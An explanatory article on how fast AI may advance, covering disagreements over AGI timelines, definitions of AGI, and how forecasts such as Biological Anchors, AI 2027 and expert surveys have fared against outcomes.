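# How fast will AI advance? Pessimism about progress and the risk of underestimating it

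## What the disagreement is about

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. People who study the field disagree about how long that pace will last and how soon AI will change work, research and the economy. Most of the leading systems build on large language models, which are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Some forecasters expect AI to take over AI research in 2027. Others think it will take decades for a machine to match people across intellectual work, and a few eminent researchers think language models will never do so.

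In this dispute, pessimism means expecting AI's abilities, or their effects, to grow slowly. It is not a view about whether the results will be good. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects very rapid progress very soon and fears it. He thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until safety and security work catches up. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, expects slower progress and is hopeful about it. He told an audience in April 2026 that, at best, the field might be on a good path to human-level intelligence within five years, without having reached it. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he also expects AI to be a great help in materials science and catalysis.

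### Three speeds

People in the AI industry often predict both that AI will get much better very fast and that it will transform the world. The commentator Richard Hanania separates these predictions. He thinks events have clearly shown that the first was right, which makes the lack of disruptive change more puzzling to him. Forecasters also need to account separately for AI's ability to speed up AI development.

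Capability growth is how quickly AI systems improve at the tasks they are tested on, whether or not anyone uses them for those tasks. Self-acceleration is how much faster AI development goes because AI does part of the work. Diffusion is the spread of AI into firms, public bodies and daily life, including the changes in working habits that make it useful.

A company can make its models more capable by buying more chips, without much help from AI. Whether AI's help with research compounds depends on what else the research needs. In *Why there’s so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out that training a model takes data, algorithms and computing power, and only algorithms depend on thinking. If every good algorithmic idea takes a large experiment to find and test, a million automated researchers would spend much of their time waiting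 for chips.

Scott Alexander (2026), in *My AI Opinions*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, shows how one person can expect both fast capability growth and slow diffusion. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it an even chance of existing by 2034. He puts even odds on AI doing half of those jobs less than ten years after that, since companies have to release the system, regulators have to allow it, and employers have to fit it to their own work. He bases this estimate on the personal computer, which by his account took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being present in most of them, and halves that time because AI has so far spread faster. He also gives AI an even chance of needing less than four years to get from ordinary knowledge work to outclassing the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. So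 in most of the futures he foresees, superhuman AI exists while many offices are still working out how to use less capable systems.

These speeds affect one another. A capable enough AI could speed up its own adoption by acting as a firm's IT department and training the staff, and Alexander thinks this would outweigh other considerations once AI became superintelligent. Regulation would slow adoption, and it accounts for almost all the probability he gives to a delay of more than ten years.

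### The vocabulary of forecasts

A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen by a given date. Alexander gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His median forecast is 2034, the date by which he thinks AGI is as likely to have arrived as not. A group's median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. It doesn't show how much the answers differ, so a panel with a median of 2045 may well include a large minority who expect AGI in 2030.

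Alexander's range of dates for AGI stretches further on the late side than on the early side. In the scenario he finds most likely, AGI arrives in 2031, but his median is 2034, and a newspaper could correctly report either year as his prediction. He put the odds at three to one against AGI by 2027, so its absence then would not refute him.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, has 2,500 questions from more than 1,000 specialists. Once the best systems score close to the maximum, the benchmark is saturated and researchers can no longer use it to distinguish between them. Benchmarks also tend to use questions with a clear right answer. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that current training methods work best on these questions, because a developer can automatically reward a model for answering correctly,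 whereas much of an ordinary job has no clear right answer to check against.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of software tasks a model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Hastings-Woodhouse cites METR's early estimates of the doubling time for this length, which were seven months over the longer run and four months for 2024–25. A system that can manage one-hour tasks is a little over seven doublings away from tasks that take a working month, or about 160 hours. It would reach them in more than four years at seven months per doubling, and in about two and a half years at four months.

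### What counts as AGI

OpenAI describes AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", which doesn't exclude plumbing or nursing. Alexander's definition covers only knowledge work, so AGI in that sense could arrive even if no robot can reliably assemble a wardrobe.

By a looser standard, AI already has human-level intelligence, according to Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, San Diego, summarises their three tiers of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which the four researchers do not require because few humans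 achieve them. They hold that the best language models have passed the lower two tiers.

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, 2026) replies that this changes the meaning of the term. AGI used to mean flexible competence across a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones, and a high score on known tests does not establish that. The paper cites an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. Their verdicts often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently anyway. This is decent evidence that the models reach similar answers by a different process. How much it should change a forecast depends on the job, since a confident guess can do far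 more harm in a diagnosis than in a first draft.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has given both kinds of answer. R&D World reports that he said AGI had been achieved, defining it as an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

Alexander's estimates allow a more exact comparison, because he forecasts several milestones on one set of beliefs.

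| Milestone | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | by 2027 | by 2034 | by 2045 |
| AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | within 1 year of the above | within 4 years | within 10 years |
| AI that, given labs and factories, could advance technology by a century in one year | within 2 years of the knowledge-work milestone | within 10 years | within 50 years |

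Adding the medians gives roughly 2034, 2038 and 2044, though medians do not strictly add, and his most likely scenario puts the last milestone in the late 2030s. Someone who shared all his beliefs but reserved the term AGI for the most demanding milestone would report a date about ten years later than someone who used it for the first.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, mostly works with narrower milestones. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The update also includes a milestone much closer to the usual idea of AGI, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The superhuman AI researcher falls between the two. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places it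 roughly where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers with no AI. A company could reach that point even if its systems were useless at running a hospital.

### Who expects what

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, expects fast progress on all three counts. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University expect slow diffusion because they regard AI as a normal technology that spreads only as fast as institutions can change. LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus think present methods cannot produce general intelligence. The median expert on large panels expects AGI in decades rather than years. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a 2023 survey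 of machine-learning researchers in which the median answer was 2047.

Slow diffusion is compatible with almost any rate of technical progress. LeCun and Marcus raise a more basic objection. They question whether capability growth on the current path leads to general intelligence at all.

### Whether language models are enough

LeCun's starting point is that much of experience never passes through language. In *AI for the Real World* (2026), he estimated for Annelies Gamble that a four-year-old has taken in about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes through the eyes, based on about 16,000 waking hours and about a million bytes a second through each optic nerve. That is about as much as all the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person some 400,000 years to read. However, the comparison counts raw bytes, and one moment of vision largely repeats the moment before. Equal bytes therefore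 need not mean equal information, and the calculation cannot show how much a model could work out about the world from text.

LeCun relies more on his argument about action. He says that a system must predict what its actions will do in order to act sensibly. What he calls a world model takes the present state of the world and an imagined action and returns the next state, so that a planner can try out sequences of actions before committing to one. In his view, language models just produce the next word and have nothing to search through, and the step-by-step reasoning that newer models write out before answering is a very inefficient workaround. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports that he also links the absence of domestic robots and fully self-driving cars to the models' uselessness with real-world signals such as video.

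LeCun's own design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, predicts an abstract summary of the next state and leaves out details that nobody could foresee. If you stand a pen on your palm and let go, it will fall, but you can't predict which way. A system that must predict every pixel wastes effort on the direction of the fall. LeCun spent about ten years trying and failing to make pixel prediction work before he changed course. He has a stake in the answer as executive chairman of AMI Labs, which has raised over a billion dollars to build world models. Gamble's firm is an investor. LeCun does concede that language models work well in coding and mathematics, where reasoning is more or less manipulating symbols.

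Marcus bases his argument on language models' record of errors. In December 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4, he predicted that it would still state falsehoods fluently, reason unreliably about the physical world and make baffling mistakes. Marcus (2025), in *Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, maintains that nearly all of these predictions held for every later model. He thinks AGI is achievable, and Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reports his view of language models. He believes they lack explicit symbols and rules working alongside the neural network, a combination called neurosymbolic AI.

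Marcus's list is better evidence of what kinds of mistakes AI systems make than of how often they make them. He grants that GPT-5 is more impressive than the original ChatGPT, and a system could halve its error rate every year while still making every type of error he named. He also argues, in Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), that the big companies have quietly begun adding symbolic methods, for instance in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. If he is right, they are already adding what he says is missing, and the delay may be short.

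In his reply, *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander grants for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new method. He asks how big the missing idea is and how long ideas of that size take to arrive. The transformer, the design underlying today's language models, dates from 2017, nine years before he wrote, and he dates modern deep learning to 2010. He then applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that a wait that has lasted *a* years will probably last about *a* more. His figures fit a formula in which the chance of waiting more than *t* further years is *a*/(*a* + *t*). This gives a 25% chance of an advance as big as the transformer within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For an advance as big as deep learning, it gives a 25% chance within about five years and a 50% chance within sixteen. He adds that a new method could catch up quickly, because most of the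 five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, which the companies have now done.

The answer depends a lot on where the count starts. If it starts from the multi-layer perceptron of 1967, an early neural network on Alexander's list of landmarks, the same formula gives a one-in-four chance within about twenty years. The formula also estimates the wait for some advance of a given size, which may not be the one AGI needs.

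A reader commenting on *Foom and Doom 1*, a LessWrong post, argues that people hold very short timelines only because language models have succeeded, so anyone who thinks these models will fall short has no compelling reason to expect something much better within five or ten years. Alexander answers that the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace and that AI will increasingly help search for better approaches. LeCun's concession about coding and mathematics supports this answer because, as Hastings-Woodhouse observes, AI research requires those skills. A language model without physical skills might therefore still help researchers find its successor.

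## How earlier forecasts of AI turned out

Since 2021, researchers have checked quite a few AI forecasts that gave a number and a deadline. Such forecasts are easier to judge than the disagreement between LeCun and Alexander about what language models will become, which nobody can yet settle.

### Test scores from 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that rewards accurate predictions. MATH has problems from high-school mathematics contests, and MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level. The third benchmark covered video recognition, and the fourth, adversarial CIFAR-10, measured robustness, meaning how well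 a system classifies small pictures altered to fool it.

When the forecasts were made, the best system scored 6.9% on MATH. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the actual figure was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the best system reached 67.5%. Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence intervals. The forecasters came close on video (73.0% predicted, 75.3% reached) and were too optimistic about robustness (70.4% predicted, 66.6% reached).

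The MATH result was partly luck. Google's Minerva model set the 50.3% record on the day the forecasts came due, and the previous best score was about 7%. If Minerva had come out a day later, the forecasts would have been modest overestimates instead of huge underestimates. But the delay would not have made the longer-range forecasts accurate. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, to predict the MATH score in 2026, and the group gave only about a one-in-four chance that it would be above 50.3%.

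Forecasters did better once they had seen one such surprise. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) scored his own July 2022 predictions for June 2023. He had given a 41% chance to a MATH score below the actual result, and a 66% chance to an MMLU score below the actual result. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better, but Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU for a second time.

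### The 2022 tournament

The largest test of forecasters from this period is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions across many subjects, and 89 experts on particular risks. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they deliberated in four stages and were rewarded both for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

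The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI results that later occurred. By mid-2025 the Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
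| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters gave these four results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. All four happened, which is a poor score even though events rated at one in ten do sometimes happen. However, the four results aren't independent. The same improvement in language models raised all of them, so a forecaster who misjudged that improvement would miss all four. The olympiad question also asked for the year in which AI would win gold. A question like this can be scored early only if AI succeeds early, so a first round of scoring includes the errors of people who expected too little progress, but the errors of people who expected too much can't be scored for years.

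The participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to be removing hundreds of thousands of tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, but the real figure was about 10,000.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than individual answers, but it still didn't beat the algorithm. The Institute warns that many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly or events that were unlikely, which suit a simple algorithm.

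The tournament's forecast of training costs looks worse than any of its forecasts of test scores. Both groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost roughly $100 million to $180 million. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI, objected in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in 2023 that the cost would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. The State of AI Report, an annual review whose writers grade their own predictions, predicted in its 2023 edition that someone would spend over $1 billion on a single model within a year. Its writers marked that as a miss in 2024 but have since noted that spending has passed that level.

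### Measures other than test scores

Benchmarks are only one measure of AI progress, and forecasters have not underestimated all the others. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, with prize money attached. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. These covered benchmark scores, computing power, the number of papers published in various subfields, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies.

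Prieto looked at where each actual result fell in the crowd's forecast distribution. If the crowd had no bias, results would fall equally often at every percentile. Across all the questions they did, as far as the test could detect. When he split the questions by category, he found that the crowd had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated both computing power and publications. It also overestimated the economic indicators, but by so little that chance could explain it.

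That is consistent with AI doing surprisingly well on defined tests while its effects lag behind. Prieto doubts some of the measures. Some of the computing questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations rather than AI, and the number of new papers over six months depends heavily on conference deadlines. Most of the questions were also settled before ChatGPT's release or soon after it. The crowd was not very accurate, and about 30% of its forecasts did no better than giving every possible answer equal probability.

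### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

By the end of 2024, people who followed AI closely had stopped underestimating its progress on most benchmarks. The AI Digest, a website about AI capabilities, asked its readers to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, reviewed the results.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
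|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = expert reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% (71.7% after OpenAI announced its o3 model) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
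| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. Their forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low, partly because many of them thought AI companies would avoid publishing scores that revealed strong hacking skills. Their forecast of 88% for SWE-bench Verified was too high. Epoch has run many models on that benchmark and found that at least one of them had solved each of 87% of the problems, so a single system would have needed to solve more problems than all those models together to reach 88%.

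The survey's starting figure for revenue was out of date. The three companies' annualised revenue at the end of 2024 was nearer $6.4 billion. Many respondents who explained their reasoning expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling from $6.4 billion would give $19.2 billion, and actual revenue was still more than 50% higher than that.

Most of the forecasters came through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They were therefore more likely than typical forecasters to be too optimistic about benchmarks. Cotra, who finished third, reports in her review for Planned Obsolescence that she overestimated nearly every benchmark but underestimated revenue, which she put at about $17 billion. She points out that this reverses the usual view that people underestimate test scores and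 overestimate usefulness.

In late 2025, a broader panel also underestimated AI progress. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI scientists, industry figures, economists and superforecasters, forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming tasks. *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the 2025 paper that introduced the tasks, reported that the best model without outside tools had solved none of the hard problems. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

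A reader's comment under that report suggests the result was less surprising than it seemed. The set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's score meant it had solved five. Earlier models had each solved one, but between them they had solved three different problems. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so the experts' forecast of 14% amounts to about two correct answers. That forecast was still too low, but this isn't much evidence that AI progress is four years ahead of expectations.

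Cotra's forecasts for 2026 were mostly about tasks. In January she named an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, and gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each easier task by December and a 20% chance of managing each harder one. She checked the forecasts on 13 August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), with two AI models doing much of the research. Several systems had a perfect score at the 2026 olympiad, and Anthropic's Claude had finished two Pokémon games. AI agents had also settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, though it was unclear whether they could write up the results well enough for a top journal. She thought they were still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests, because they lacked the reliability and judgement. Overall, she thought milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

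The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* contrasts two predictions of when AI would match the best human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver said 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two. In 2026 the Institute found several models statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its own benchmark (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Cowen's prediction looks much closer than Silver's, although a team of ten professionals still beat the leading bots on a shared set of 99 questions in Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results*.

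### Predictions that came too early

People have been predicting AI too soon for as long as the field has existed. Herbert Simon, one of its founders, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. In 1985 they were still far from that. In 1958, he and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, 39 years after the prediction. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the delay was due to how long machines took to play well enough, not to slow adoption.

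The difference between performing one skill and doing a whole job explains more of the later failures. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years on, hospitals still train and employ radiologists, who talk to other doctors and carry out procedures as well as reading scans. Elon Musk told Tesla's investors in April 2019 that the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Tesla carried its first paying robotaxi passengers in June 2025, in a small fleet in Austin with a safety monitor in each car.

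Company leaders have made similar predictions about general AI. In March 2024 Musk wrote on X that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* lists his current forecast as AGI by the end of 2026. Anthropic has predicted what it calls powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turns this into a testable claim and gives it a probability of about 6%.

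Cases like these are weak evidence of how often forecasts are wrong, because the speakers gave a date instead of a range of probabilities, several of them had something to sell, and people remember the boldest failures. Other memorable forecasts underestimated progress. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter once felt that anything like a human mind was hundreds of years away, but in 2023 he said that the accelerating progress had caught him completely off guard.

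In 2016, the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning experts when AI would reach a range of milestones. According to Planned Obsolescence, the experts were reasonably well calibrated overall, but games and robotics advanced more slowly than they expected, and language and programming more quickly. When the group repeated the survey in mid-2022, the experts expected that AI would take years to write a decent high-school history essay, but ChatGPT could do it within months.

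The State of AI Report has a more even record, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 predictions its writers have graded. They say their misses were more often wrong about timing than direction. In 2018, for instance, they predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year, and this had happened by 2022. In a July 2026 analysis, their predictions were most accurate about what AI companies would build and sell, and least accurate about investment and geopolitics. Because they choose and grade the predictions themselves, the overall hit rate is less informative than the comparison between subjects.

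### Biological Anchors

In 2020 Cotra published Biological Anchors, a forecast of AGI that Astral Codex Ten calls the landmark of the early 2020s. She estimated how much computation training such a system would take and how quickly developers were gaining access to that much. Her estimate of the amount required was a weighted average of five guesses, one of which was that a machine as capable as a person might need about as much computing power as a human brain. She estimated the supply from how much companies would spend, the price of computation, and algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get the same result from less computation. Her central date for AGI was in the 2050s.

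Most of Cotra's premises have held up. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her with seeing that progress would come mainly from more computation, and with coming close on both spending and prices, so that she more or less predicted the boom in data centres. Her large error was to assume that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. Later data from Epoch AI puts the annual gain at about 200%, a tripling.

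Epoch estimates that the computation used for training grows by a factor of about 3.6 each year. If methods also improve by 30% a year, the combined effect grows by a factor of roughly 4.7 a year and takes nine years to reach a millionfold increase. If methods instead improve threefold each year, the combined factor is 10.8 and a millionfold increase takes just under six years.

Cotra's figure came mainly from a study of how much computation a program needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. That requirement had halved about every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate for AGI, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined task than on something so broad. Later research found instead that methods improve much more slowly on easy old tasks, where people have already found the obvious savings, than at the frontier. Cotra had said that she had spent the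 least time on this part of the model.

Nobody can yet check Cotra's date against the outcome, as Steinhardt could with the MATH forecasts, because the 2050s haven't arrived. Astral Codex Ten calls it implausible because most current estimates fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, so this part of its verdict is based on other forecasts. Cotra had moved her own estimate to 2040 by 2022. In 2023, the AI forecasting researcher Tom Davidson produced a version of the model that allowed for AI speeding up its own development, and the median moved from 2053 to 2043.

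### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a month-by-month story about an invented company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. In the scenario, AI fully automates coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI, and his co-author Eli Lifland tops the all-time leaderboard of a RAND forecasting programme, according to Kokotajlo and Lifland.

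In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year forecast of AI up to 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander judges it to have been right about nearly everything. Two of its misses were events that happened sooner than Kokotajlo predicted. The United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022 instead of 2024, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 instead of 2025. The surge in AI propaganda that he predicted didn't happen. Alexander is not a neutral judge, because he helped write AI 2027 with Kokotajlo.

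Lifland and his coauthors never presented the scenario as certain. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he explains that they wanted it to be as plausible as such a detailed story can be, and that its overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. They also included numerical predictions, and in February 2026 they graded the ones for 2025.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimates, for each quantitative measure, how fast actual progress was compared with the AI 2027 scenario. A score of 0.5 means that a measure changed half as much as predicted. Overall, progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026, with more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo's preliminary estimate was about 75%.

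The accuracy of AI 2027's forecasts varied a lot from one measure to another. AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best system scored 74.5%. It predicted annualised revenue of $18 billion for OpenAI, which reached about $20 billion. It also predicted that a leading company would be worth $500 billion by June 2025, a value OpenAI reached only by October. On METR's measure of the length of coding task that AI can complete 80% of the time, progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of AI 2027's own model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on its published graph, a curve that contained an error.

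The forecast also scored low on uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up the people who work with it, mostly because the forecasters revised their starting point. The AI Futures Project explains that a METR experiment published after the forecast led them to lower their estimate of uplift in early 2025. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore about the same as their original estimate for the start of the year. They were wrong about where uplift already stood, but that is weaker evidence that they misjudged how fast it was growing.

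The 65% depends partly on how the authors averaged. There were only 15 numerical predictions, seven of them about computing power. According to the notes in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors averaged by category instead so that computing power wouldn't dominate, which is reasonable and also gave them a less flattering result.

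If the pace stayed at 65%, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028. The authors expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly in future, and with that adjustment the earlier grade implied a period from mid-2028 to mid-2030. All these dates assume that the forecast is wrong only about timing. The score for 2025 doesn't test whether automated coding leads to superintelligence at all, so it gives people who doubt that no reason to change their minds.

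The authors also checked the story's descriptions of 2025 and found most of them on track. AI assistants that could order food or handle a spreadsheet did appear and struggled to attract users, while coding agents spread quickly. But the authors overestimated the gap between companies. In the story, OpenBrain leads by three to nine months, and they now put the real gap between the top American companies at two months or less.

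### Test scores and real-world effects

Epoch AI quotes Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, as saying that models become more impressive at the rate that people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate that people with long timelines predict. Many people see this pattern in the record. Forecasts made between 2019 and 2022 give good support to the first half of the claim, if test scores are the measure of impressiveness. Metaculus users underestimated progress on benchmarks overall, as did nearly everyone who forecast MATH or MMLU scores before mid-2022. The exception was robustness, which may be closer than the other benchmarks to what a hospital or a car needs.

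The forecasts for 2025 underestimated progress less consistently. Of the AI Digest respondents' five benchmark forecasts, two were too low, two were about right and one was too high. By then they had allowed for rapid progress, as Steinhardt had after his first year. Members of the broader panel who hadn't, such as the median expert on LiveCodeBench Pro, were still surprised by how fast AI advanced.

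The evidence that forecasters overestimate real-world effects is weaker than Patel's remark suggests. Prieto's economic questions showed no clear bias, and his clearest overestimates concerned supercomputers and publication counts, which aren't effects of AI. Public concern about technology was far below the forecasts for 2025, but revenue, the most concrete of these measures, was almost double the median forecast. Revenue reflects what customers will pay, so it is a fair sign of use but a poor measure of how much more work gets done. The best evidence of overestimation comes from driverless cars and radiologists, but people usually cite those cases because the predictions failed.

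The choice of questions probably also inflates AI's success on tests. A benchmark's makers usually want one that current systems fail, so scores start near the bottom and have far more room to rise than to fall. Companies then train their models on similar problems. Cotra notes in Planned Obsolescence that she picked her 2026 milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Nobody has built a comparable set of questions about the vaguer parts of a job, so forecasters have had little chance to be wrong about them.

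Accuracy on short-term forecasts may not show whose forecasts about AGI to trust. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends regular tournaments on questions six to 24 months ahead, but treats extending the results to distant dates as an open problem. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and how much long-run risk they saw. The tournament's next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

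## What experts and forecasting panels expect now

In surveys of AI researchers, superforecasters and economists, the central estimates for when AI will match human workers range from 2042 to the end of the century, depending on the question. The AI Futures Project expects a narrower milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, in 2027. When researchers repeat a survey, the dates are usually earlier.

### The AI Impacts surveys

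AI Impacts has put almost the same questions to AI researchers in four surveys since 2016. The latest answers date from December 2024 but were not published until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published in 2023 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. It received 2,052 responses (10%) and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

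The best-known question is about high-level machine intelligence, which AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore advantages that come simply from being human, such as being eligible for a jury, and to consider only whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would use them for it.

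In 2016 the researchers' combined forecast was a 50% chance of such machines by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. The biggest change was between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, one done before ChatGPT's release and the other after.

Perhaps very few of the researchers would have picked 2042 themselves. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. An analyst then fits a smooth curve to each person's answers and combines the curves, and both steps involve judgement. Suppose half of a group is sure that AI will reach the milestone in the 2030s and the other half is sure that it won't before 2080. The combined probability would stay at 50% from 2040 to 2080, so a small change of method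 could move the headline date by forty years.

### All tasks and all occupations

AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to do every occupation. In December 2024, the 50% date for that was 2098, 56 years after the 50% date for every task.

In each of the last three surveys, the forecast date for machines being able to do every occupation was decades later than the date for every task. It should be no later, because an occupation is a collection of tasks, and once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too.

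| Survey | 50% date, all tasks | 50% date, all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 or 2060, depending on rounding | 2164 | about 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

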